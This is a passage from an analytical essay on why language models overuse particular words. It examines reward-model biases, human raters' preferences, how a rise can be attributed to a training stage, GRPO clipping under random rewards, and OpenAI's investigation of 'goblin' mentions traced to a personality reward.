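
$$R(\text{word}) - R(\text{synonym}) = a + b\,\log\frac{p_0(\text{word})}{p_0(\text{synonym})}$$

*b* measures how strongly the reward depends on likelihood, and *a* is the advantage that remains when the base model assigns both texts the same probability. In the ideal case with a KL penalty of strength β, the sharpening exponent is γ = 1 + *b*/β and the push is δ = *a*/β. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.05 and β is 0.1, then γ is 1.5 and δ is 3, so the push multiplies the word's odds by about 20.

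Christian and colleagues had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", rather than swapping words in longer responses. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for the Gemma models. Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code.

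"Sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, was near the top of the Gemma model's list. It also scored well as the *worst* thing ever. When a word scores well on opposite questions, the reward may favour the word itself rather than its meaning. But "depends" and "impossible" also scored well on both questions, and they are at least sensible ways to avoid answering.

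The study also includes a real case of an apparent preference that depends on whether a control is included, though it concerns how common words are in English rather than their likelihood in a base model. Common words tended to score higher, but positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues also controlled for how positive or negative each word was. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

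| Question | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

A preference for positive words could explain most of the effect for the "best" question, but the effect persisted for the "worst" question. The abstract's general claim that reward models overvalue frequent tokens therefore holds much better for some questions than for others.

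A reward model's preference for a word may come from its pretrained model rather than from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama version ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version favoured words about relationships. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took about 100,000 pairs or more, and even that was not enough in a further test with Qwen. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in their word probabilities.

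A preference latent in a base model can thus return as part of the reward. If the chat model and the reward model share a base, this adds to sharpening, and the slope *b* should capture much of it. If they have different bases, a preference from the reward model's pretraining can become a word-specific push on the chat model. Either way, a high score for "nuanced" doesn't show that any rater liked the word, so researchers should have people rate the same swapped texts.

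Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with people's on five features, including length, vagueness and jargon. They collected three judgements on each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature, with raters in the United States and the United Kingdom for most of them. On jargon, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of raters in more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models may have exaggerated slight imbalances in their training data, but the models may also have inherited some of these preferences from their base models.

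Their method needs some adjustment to test a single word. They had the language model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, so that both versions compared were rewrites. In their jargon example, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis" and the rest of the sentence changes too. A script that replaces only the word, followed by a human check that the sentence still works, would better isolate the word's effect.

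### Juzek and Ward's experiments with raters

Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer texts that contain overused words. In 2024 they recruited 201 people in India to compare pairs of abstracts written by ChatGPT-3.5. One abstract in each pair contained at least three of their 21 overused words, and the other contained none. After exclusions they had 607 ratings. The raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant.

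"Delve" seems to have caused much of this. When it appeared in the first sentence, raters chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, raters split almost evenly, slightly favouring the overused words. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. They had not planned to analyse the "delve" pairs separately, and they call the experiment inconclusive.

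The instruction to include particular words also made some abstracts worse. One includes the claim that its findings "surpass previous knowledge and highlight the advancements in comprehending the relationship" between blood pressure and recovery. Ratings from people who had read about "delve" by 2024 are also poor evidence of what the people whose judgements shaped ChatGPT before its release preferred.

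In Juzek and Ward's 2025 experiment, Llama 3.2 Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from lists of keywords, without being told which words to use. Juzek and Ward kept versions of 90 to 110 words and removed any that contained one of the 21 overused words from the first study, including "delve". To score each of the remaining 8,710 texts, they took the percentage by which Instruct used each word more than the base model did, added up these percentages, and divided the total by 1,000. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7.

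The 400 raters were recruited in Global South countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because companies often hire raters there. Many failed the attention checks, and 4,039 ratings remained after exclusions. The raters chose the text with more suspect words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward's main test, with *p* < 0.01, treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but they come from 213 people judging 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and report its estimate of 0.524, with a *z* value of 33.2, as confirmation. However, that *z* value compares the estimate with zero, whereas raters with no preference would score 0.5. The same figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.493 to 0.555. The raters leaned towards the suspect words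 in these 30 pairs, but it is much less certain that they would do so in a new set.

Raters chose the high-scoring text only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. The overall average implies that about eight of the 30 pairs had the word in the high-scoring text. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern afterwards and suggest that participants may have seen "nuanced" as a sign of AI, as they had "delve".

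This is a problem for the idea that raters' taste explains each word's rise, because "nuanced" rose more than any other word between the base and Instruct versions of Llama. A single use adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average total for the high-scoring texts, so the pairs with "nuanced" also had the largest gaps in score. If the score measured what raters like, raters should have shown the strongest preference in these pairs. But the 8.3 appears to be based on one use of "nuanced" in the base model's output, so it may be a poor measure of the word's appeal. Llama may also have learned the word from demonstrations, or from raters who had no reason to be suspicious of it.

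The experiment suggests only that a plausible group of raters can slightly favour texts with more of these words. With the penalty β at 0.1, a preference of 52.4% would multiply the ratio of favoured to other texts by about 2.6, and a weaker penalty would increase the ratio further.

This result does not show a preference for any particular word. The two texts in a pair differ in many words and often in sentence structure, and the score combines all the suspect words. Raters might like one suspect word, dislike another and not notice the rest. Juzek and Ward looked for other differences that might explain the choices and found no clear pattern, but they could not rule out such differences.

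It also does not rule out typicality. The high-scoring texts contain more words that the base model seldom used, but their sentences could still be more predictable as a whole. Juzek and Ward did not measure how likely each text was under the base model. Their texts and the base version of Llama 3.2 are public, so anyone could check whether raters preferred the likelier text in each pair, but thirty pairs are too few for a precise answer. New pairs that differ in one word would be better, if there were enough of them for a separate estimate for each word.

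Later papers differ on how much Juzek and Ward established. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study of why language models overuse the "not X but Y" construction, correctly reports that their 2024 paper left the role of human feedback open. It then argues that if preference tuning can inflate single words, it can also inflate a construction. It calls this an inference because it compares human writing only with instruction-tuned models, not with a base model.

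### The dialects of the raters

If raters do prefer these words, the reason might be their dialect, as the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian in 2024. AI companies often outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, so the raters may have taught models to write more like them. Willison called this "a pretty solid theory" in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, but it was a conjecture with little data behind it.

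Juzek and Ward checked part of this in 2024 by looking for the 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many national varieties. They found no variety in which the words were especially common, but most varieties have samples of only about a million words. "Delve" occurs 1.2 times per million words on Wikipedia and 2.2 times in a large collection of mostly news, so we would expect only one or two uses per variety. A variety that used it three times as often would have perhaps four to seven, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

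A variety of English that used "delves" as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did would have stood out in the corpus. The corpus is therefore evidence against the idea that ChatGPT simply writes in its raters' dialect, but it doesn't rule out a mild regional preference that training amplified.

The experiments with raters don't settle the question either. The raters in India disliked abstracts that opened with "delve", but Nigerian raters might not share that dislike, and the Indian raters may have been reacting to the word's reputation. The mostly African raters in 2025 never saw "delve", because Juzek and Ward had removed it. Neither experiment included a comparison group from Britain or the United States, so neither could show that a preference was regional. Juzek and Ward wrote in 2025 that follow-up work had not substantiated the conjecture.

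Evidence from other languages is indirect. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* reports that GPT-4.1-mini overuses verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages when it continues news sentences. Nigerian English is unlikely to explain the overuse of a Finnish verb directly. The paper considers it plausible that a preference learned from English feedback could spread to words with similar meanings in other languages, but a preference learned from mostly English pretraining data could spread in the same way. The rankings of overused English words also differ between companies' models. GPT's rankings correlated at 0.85 with those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only at 0.46 with those of Google's Gemini. Either different groups of raters or different base models could produce this gap.

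Juzek and Ward mention two other reasons why raters might favour these words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may be picking up a younger generation's vocabulary. The task itself may also be responsible, because people who skim unfamiliar text under time pressure may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing the same one-word swaps to older and younger raters in several countries, with and without a time limit.

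## Why a rise at one training stage does not show that the stage caused it

With an open model, a researcher can count how often the word appears after each stage of training and attribute the preference to the stage with the largest increase. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reasons this way about bold type in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Allen Institute's series. The model used bold type about 1.1 times per response after SFT and 6.1 times after DPO, and the paper concludes that DPO causes the heavier formatting.

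In a narrow sense, DPO did cause the rise, since the two checkpoints differ only in the DPO training and the rate would otherwise have stayed at 1.1. But the rise does not show that DPO created the preference, or that the preference pairs favour bold type. The SFT checkpoint already used bold about once per response, so DPO may have sharpened an existing preference. Longer responses could also have produced the rise, since in the same paper, replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34 after DPO.

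With words, people usually make this mistake when they see that a word is rare before a stage and common after it, and conclude that the stage must have introduced it.

### How the inference goes wrong

An earlier stage may have caused a shift too small to notice. Suppose SFT raises a word's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 at places where it would fit. The word is now a hundred times as likely, but a researcher who samples 200 such places has a 13% chance of never seeing it. Even two or three uses would be easy to overlook beside the roughly 40 expected if the next stage raises the probability to 20%.

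A stage can also change the topics or register of the model's answers without changing which word the model picks in a given passage. Separating contexts from choices, as described earlier, checks for this.

The data used in a training stage may come from a model that already overused the word. According to Karouzos and colleagues, SFT for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If those models overuse a word, SFT can pass the preference on to Olmo 3, but this doesn't explain where the preference first arose.

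An earlier stage may also have enlarged the rise by eliminating rival words. If a word has a probability of 1% and DPO multiplies its odds by 10, applying DPO directly to the base model raises the probability to about 9%. If SFT first eliminates most of the rival words and so raises the word to 10%, the same tenfold increase in odds takes it to 53%. DPO then seems to have added 43 percentage points instead of 8, although the preference pairs favour the word no more strongly.

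Finally, sampling settings can keep a word out of the output until its probability crosses a threshold. Its first appearance after a training stage is then better evidence that it crossed the threshold than that the stage created the preference.

### One rise on two scales

Consider an invented word with a probability of 0.0001 in the base model, 0.01 after SFT and 0.2 after DPO, always at places where it would fit. The credit that each stage receives depends on the scale:

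| Scale | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | SFT's share | DPO's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.0099 | +0.19 | 5% | 95% |
| Log-odds | +4.62 | +3.21 | 59% | 41% |
| Frequency in samples at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 | 0 | +0.09 | 0% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the word has only one alternative. After SFT, the alternative has 99% of the probability, so top-p excludes the word. After DPO, top-p keeps the word, but the low temperature reduces its probability from 20% to about 9%.

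Users will notice a word that appears one time in five and overlook one that appears one time in a hundred, so probability is the natural scale for describing what they see. Log-odds is better for describing how far training moved the model. SFT multiplied the word's odds by 101 and DPO by 25, so SFT made the larger change on this scale.

Neither share is a causal effect. SFT's contribution to the final 0.2 depends on what DPO would have done without it, and the three checkpoints contain no information about that. All of the following are compatible with the same three measurements:

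| Probability if DPO had started from the base model | What SFT contributed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nothing, since DPO produces the habit by itself |
| 0.0025 | A 101-fold increase in the odds, independent of DPO's 25-fold increase |
| 0.0001 | A precondition, since DPO has no effect on the word until SFT has raised it |

Splitting the rise between SFT and DPO by log-odds makes sense only if each stage multiplies the odds by its own factor, whether or not the other stage is run. If DPO alone would have reached 0.2, the log-odds split gives SFT 59% of the credit for a rise that would have happened without it. If DPO does nothing without SFT, skipping SFT removes the whole rise and skipping DPO removes 95% of it, so the two effects add up to 195%.

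Reinforcement learning quite plausibly depends on an earlier stage, because it can't directly reward a word that the model never samples.

### Diversity in Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues followed 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters through three lines of training. They gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and stories, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. They used a separate model to represent the meaning of each response as a vector, and measured diversity as the average distance between the vectors. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

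| Line of training | SFT | DPO | RL | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Much of Instruct's loss of diversity occurred during DPO, but little of Think's did, so studying only one of these models would give a misleading picture of DPO's effect. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to how much diversity each model had left when DPO began. Think had already lost so much during SFT that little remained for DPO to remove.

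The −38 for Instruct covers two rounds of SFT, because Instruct-SFT starts from Think-SFT and not from the base model. Diversity was 38% of the base value after Think-SFT and 62% after Instruct-SFT, so the second round raised it by 24 points. Treating −38 as the effect of that round alone gets the sign wrong. *Not X, but When* avoids this error by comparing each checkpoint with the documented checkpoint it was trained from.

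The averages also hide that a training stage can have opposite effects on different tasks. On grade-school mathematics, DPO raised the diversity of Instruct from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. On news summaries, DPO cut diversity from 0.223 to 0.075, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Likewise, a word could become more common mainly because of DPO in summaries but another stage in stories.

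The RL-Zero line is the most useful for identifying causes because it skips training stages. Its results show that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't have to destroy diversity. This is hardly surprising for stories, since the rewards had nothing to do with creative writing and the stories were no better than the base model's.

The comparison between Think and Instruct is harder to interpret. Think-SFT learned from two models and Instruct-SFT from a wider range of sources, but they also started from different checkpoints and differ in whether their examples include reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues say that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the composition of the data, and they leave experiments that change the data directly for future work. Their evidence does not establish the stronger claim in their abstract that data composition determines the collapse.

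They did intervene once, by suppressing the Think models' reasoning so that the models answered immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, but their detailed results for summaries look different. On one set of news articles, Think-SFT's diversity score was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.249 without it, close to the base model's 0.279. Suppressing the reasoning also made the summaries much worse, so some of the added variety may consist of mistakes. Even so, the apparent effect of SFT on this task depends heavily on whether the researcher lets the model reason before answering.

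Other researchers have attributed the change to different stages. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier papers that attribute lost diversity to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. In three open training pipelines, Parikh finds that SFT is the largest single step towards the one-word answers that most models give. Parikh also cites work on some of the same checkpoints arguing that SFT reveals and amplifies a convergence already present in the base model. These papers use different models, tasks and measures, so their findings may all be correct for what they measured.

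None of this is direct evidence about a particular word. In the Olmo 3 study, *lexical* diversity generally held steady or rose, although the reinforcement learning stage reduced it slightly on most tasks. This measure is based on how many distinct word sequences a set of responses contains. For Think's stories it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Neither measure would detect an overused word. If all 16 stories for a prompt were 500 words long and each contained "tapestry" once, the repetitions would account for only 15 of 8,000 words, so lexical diversity could still be high.

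### Changing the word and training again

The most direct test is to replace the word in one stage's data and repeat the stage. For example, if "delve" jumps in frequency at DPO, a researcher can replace it with "explore" throughout the preference pairs and rerun DPO from the same SFT checkpoint. If "delve" stays near its SFT level, the jump depended on the word being in the pairs. If it rises as much as before, the word did not need to be in the pairs, and sharpening or a change of style is the more likely cause.

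The replacement has to cover rejected responses as well as chosen ones. Otherwise every remaining "delve" would be in a rejected response, and DPO would train the model to avoid the word. Replacing the word is better than deleting every pair that contains it, because deletion would also remove particular topics and styles.

Two training runs can differ by chance, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds. A further control would swap two unrelated words in about as many places, to check whether editing the data itself changes how often the model uses "delve". The same procedure works for SFT, with the replacement made in the demonstrations.

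Developers may already have the data to decide which words are worth retraining a model to test. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system whose developers track features such as emoji and the phrase "I feel like..." by comparing chosen with rejected responses and by measuring the model's own output after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A word that is more common in chosen responses and rises sharply after DPO is a good candidate, although both patterns could arise because chosen responses are more formal.

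There is similar evidence for the Mandarin phrase meaning "not X, but Y", which became more frequent at DPO in two open model families. *Not X, but When* also tested five public reward models on pairs of answers that differed in whether they used this phrase or the reordered "Y, not X". When the two versions had equal quality scores, three of the reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher in 73 to 78% of the comparisons that weren't ties. That makes it more plausible that DPO pushed the open models towards the phrase. But another of the five tended to score the reordered version higher, so the result depends on the reward model. The preference pairs used to train the open models could favour either version.

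### The same training on different models

A researcher can also keep the post-training fixed and change the starting model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for the string "python". They trained ten models with GRPO on the same mathematics problems, using five different rewards, including one for correct answers, one for a particular incorrect answer, and one given at random.

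They tracked "python" because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, often writes Python code in its working, even though it cannot run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training. The table shows this share for four of the models and how it changed when training rewarded correct answers.

| Starting model | Answers with code before training | Effect of rewarding correct answers |
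|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | sharp rise, then gradual fall |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | fall |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | fall |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | no meaningful change |

The same training stage can therefore make a string more common in one model and less common in another, and leave it absent from a third. This is partly because code helps only some of these models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often when it used code, while Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT were right less often.

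The OLMo base model never wrote code on the 500 test problems, and the SFT version nearly always did. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without SFT, did not produce the habit, so SFT was responsible for it in this family. It is a little less certain that SFT introduced the habit rather than strengthening a latent one, because the base model could have written code up to about 0.7% of the time and still produced none in 500 problems.

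The coin-flip reward gives the clearest evidence that a training stage can amplify a habit that its reward does not favour. The reward was unrelated to what the model wrote, yet the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code rose from 65% to 95.6%. GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so random rewards should push every habit up as often as down. In a later revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move after the model has sampled a batch of responses.

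Clipping can favour likely tokens. Suppose it takes effect once a token's probability has moved by 20% of its starting value in either direction. A token that starts at 10% stops receiving upward pushes above 12% and downward pushes below 8%. A token that starts at 90% stops receiving downward pushes below 72%, but its upward pushes are never cut off because its upper limit would be 108%, so on balance it tends to rise.

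Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by switching clipping off and, in two other setups, changing the batch sizes so that the model never moved far enough to trigger clipping. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code over 650 training steps. Accuracy in runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed and sometimes improved by chance, so a single run is not enough to draw conclusions from.

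Another experiment rewarded an answer only if it contained the string "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers. Training with the coin-flip reward ended at 95.6%, so someone who saw only the finished models could easily attribute both rates to the same cause. The difference is clearer in the odds of code, which the coin flip multiplied by about 12 and the direct reward by more than 50. The direct reward also worked much faster.

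Later papers dispute why random rewards improved the model's *accuracy*. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the improvement to test questions that had leaked into the training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training activates memorised shortcuts, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's predictions are. The model's use of code increased whichever explanation is right, but the range of prompts affected might depend on the explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped using code when they recast familiar problems with a different story. Its preference for code was tied to a particular kind of prompt, so the increase may be limited to such prompts too.

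An experiment on an overused word would start with two base models that differ in how much they favour it. In an invented example, the odds of "delve" against "explore" are 1 to 20 in one base model and 1 to 2 in the other, a tenfold gap. Giving both the same post-training could lead to several outcomes:

| What the post-training does | Odds in the two chat models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpens with γ = 2 | 1 to 400 and 1 to 4 | 100-fold |
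| Multiplies the odds of "delve" by 30 | 1.5 to 1 and 15 to 1 | 10-fold |
| Teaches both models to match the same demonstrations | the same in both | none |

The size of the gap is therefore more informative than whether the word rose. Skobelev and colleagues observed a pattern like that in the last row, where fine-tuning on human answers moved different models towards the same level of diversity.

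### Planting a preference in pretraining

Existing base models differ in many ways at once, which weakens comparisons between them. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on known mixtures of text. The mixtures included up to three collections of worked mathematics problems with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers and tracked which format the models used.

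The models typically converged on a single format within one pass through the training problems, though not always the format that was most common at the start. In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of the answers were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but almost all ended up in the TinyGSM format.

A reward for correctness favours whatever is common in correct answers. Most correct answers would be TinyGSM answers if those were right more than 2.2 times as often as OpenMathInstruct1 answers. In most of the experiments, the format that became dominant during reinforcement learning was the one that gave the most accurate answers beforehand.

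In one exception, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The base model still divided its answers between the formats in much the same way, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but reinforcement learning made the OpenMathInstruct1 format dominant, and overall accuracy suffered. The amount of pretraining text in each format evidently affected the outcome in a way that was not visible in the base model's output. How often a base model produces something may therefore not be enough to predict what reinforcement learning will amplify.

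The format the model converged on also depended on its size. When trained on a mixture of all three collections, the model with 150 million parameters converged on TinyGSM. The model with one billion parameters converged on ordinary language, even though that was its least common format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in the format being displaced. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, shifted the model only mildly towards one format.

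The result closest to a word preference comes from a model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained only on TinyGSM. Its solutions restate the question in a note inside the code, and Python treats single and double quotation marks around the note the same way. The base model used both kinds. During reinforcement learning it settled on one, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

The same approach could test a word directly. A researcher would pretrain one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with "explore" and "examine" exchanged throughout. The researcher would then post-train two copies of each model, one on ordinary data and one on data with the two words exchanged. The preference between the words should reverse with the pretraining text if it comes from pretraining, and with the post-training data if it comes from post-training. If both stages matter,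 the four runs would show how their effects combine, which checkpoints from a single run cannot show.

The researcher could plant a preference of known strength by exchanging the words in part of the pretraining text, so that "explore" fills 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the places where either word occurs. When the starting percentage is low, post-training should increase the model's use of "explore" only if it pushes the model toward that word, rather than sharpening the preference the model already has.

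### From formats to words

The experiments on formats and code show that a habit can grow during a training stage that doesn't favour it, and that the outcome depends on the starting model. They are weaker evidence about how much each cause contributes to the overuse of any particular word.

A reward for correctness can select for a format or a method of reasoning because these affect whether an answer is correct, but the choice between "delve" and "explore" rarely does. The case of the quotation marks suggests that reinforcement learning can still make a model favor one arbitrary option over another. However, it is a single case in a very small model, and the preferred mark might have been more common in solutions that were correct for other reasons.

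The starting rates also differ greatly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers before training, whereas the base version of Llama 3.2 used "nuanced" less than once per million words. Clipping helps tokens that are already very likely. With a limit of 20%, only tokens with a probability above about 83% can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% increase would take them past 100%. This could strengthen the later words of a stock phrase once the model has begun it, but it does not explain well why a rare adjective suddenly becomes popular.

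Both studies also used rewards that a program can check, while the usually suspected sources of overused words are demonstrations and preference judgements. DPO has no sampled groups and no clipping of this kind, so the coin-flip result doesn't apply to DPO. For a word that rises at DPO, repeating that stage with the word replaced in the preference pairs would be much stronger evidence than any analogy with code. Olmo 3's preference pairs and SFT checkpoints are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run this test.

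## Two investigations tested: goblins in GPT-5 models and lighthouse keepers in Olmo 3

Two investigations from spring 2026 tried to trace overused words to their source in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ask why chat models write so many stories about lighthouse keepers named Elias. OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and usage data, while Hamilton and Mimno could search the public training data of Olmo 3. Neither investigation reports how often a base model uses these words.

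### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI now says the habit may have started earlier, which matters because a reward can't be the source of a habit that existed before it.

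The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at users' settings. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own standing instructions. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere:

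$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is a fair argument against a trend that affects every kind of answer, but a latent preference can also depend on context. Commenters on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that fantasy creatures are common in old programming slang. One quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system gathers the characters a user types. A base model trained on such text could easily use "goblin" more often when instructed to be nerdy and playful. If the instruction alone raised the base model's rate 20-fold, training would only need to raise it about another 4-fold.

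Counts across all of ChatGPT also depend on which personalities people choose. Suppose nobody uses Nerdy at first, but it later produces 2.5% of responses, and those responses mention goblins 78 times as often as others do. Total mentions would rise by 193% with no change outside Nerdy, which is more than the 175% rise that OpenAI found after GPT-5.1. The figure of 78 comes from the later analysis, so this calculation doesn't explain the first rise, but it shows that a rise of that size can occur without a change in the model's general vocabulary.

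By the same arithmetic, goblin mentions should have fallen by about two thirds when OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, if its former users' conversations then had the same rate as everyone else's. OpenAI did see a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to the retirement. But removing a prompt that brings out a word doesn't change the model, so the drop is not evidence that the preference had weakened.

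### The reward for being nerdy

OpenAI suspected that training its models to follow personality instructions was amplifying the habit. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare responses sampled during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

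This is good evidence that the reward favoured specific words. OpenAI examined a reward it had used, which outsiders who study "delve" cannot do. It also compared responses to the same task, so the reward was not merely favouring tasks in which goblins are relevant.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, so the strength of the evidence is uncertain. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the words did not affect the score, a result at least that lopsided in their favour would occur about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance. However, OpenAI singled out this reward because it stood out among several, and a search through many rewards will sometimes find a striking one by chance. That explanation is hard to believe here because goblins were already clustered under Nerdy.

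A harder problem is that two responses to the same task differ in more than one word. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and this reward was supposed to favour playfulness. To isolate the word's effect, OpenAI could replace "goblin" with "glitch" in a response and score it again. If the score barely changed, the reward favoured the surrounding style, and the word became more common along with it.

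The other words that OpenAI found suggest something between these two possibilities. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A preference for the single word "goblin" would not explain the pigeons. OpenAI's summary, that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures, fits the list better. If so, a developer who penalised only "goblin" might find the model using words like "ogre" more often.

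The audit also did not control for how likely each response was under the base model. If creature metaphors were already the most predictable way to sound nerdy, a reward that favours predictable text would also have scored them higher.

### From the Nerdy reward to GPT-5.5

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

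Transfer is plausible because the same network produces both kinds of answer. But training that raises the rate of goblin mentions by the same proportion with and without the prompt can't create a 78-fold gap between the two rates. If mentions rise from 80 to 400 per million words with the prompt and from 1 to 5 without it, for example, the rate with the prompt is 80 times as high both before and after. The gap may have existed when the tracking began, either because the prompt itself makes the model mention goblins more often or because of earlier training with the same reward. Or the gap may be much larger in users' conversations than in the samples that OpenAI tracked.

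Something else in the same training run could also have raised both rates. A second run from the same starting checkpoint without the Nerdy reward would test this. If goblins still became more common in ordinary answers, the Nerdy reward would not be the reason. OpenAI does not report such a run.

The habit could then pass from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain goblins, and the model mentions goblins more often. Some of the model's responses later become examples for SFT, which makes the word more likely still. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

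The examples containing "goblin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data came from models that already had the habit of using the word. A researcher who had only GPT-5.5's checkpoints and SFT data might have blamed SFT, because the word was in the examples and its frequency would probably have jumped at that stage, and missed the habit's origin in an earlier model.

It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came through SFT. "Many" examples is not a rate, and judging whether the number is unusual would require comparing it with human text of the same kind. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 started training before the company had found the cause, so the model's own reinforcement learning may have included the Nerdy reward, even though users never saw the personality.

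OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Removing the reward and filtering the data together is a sensible way to get rid of goblins, but if a later model doesn't mention them, nobody will know which change was responsible.

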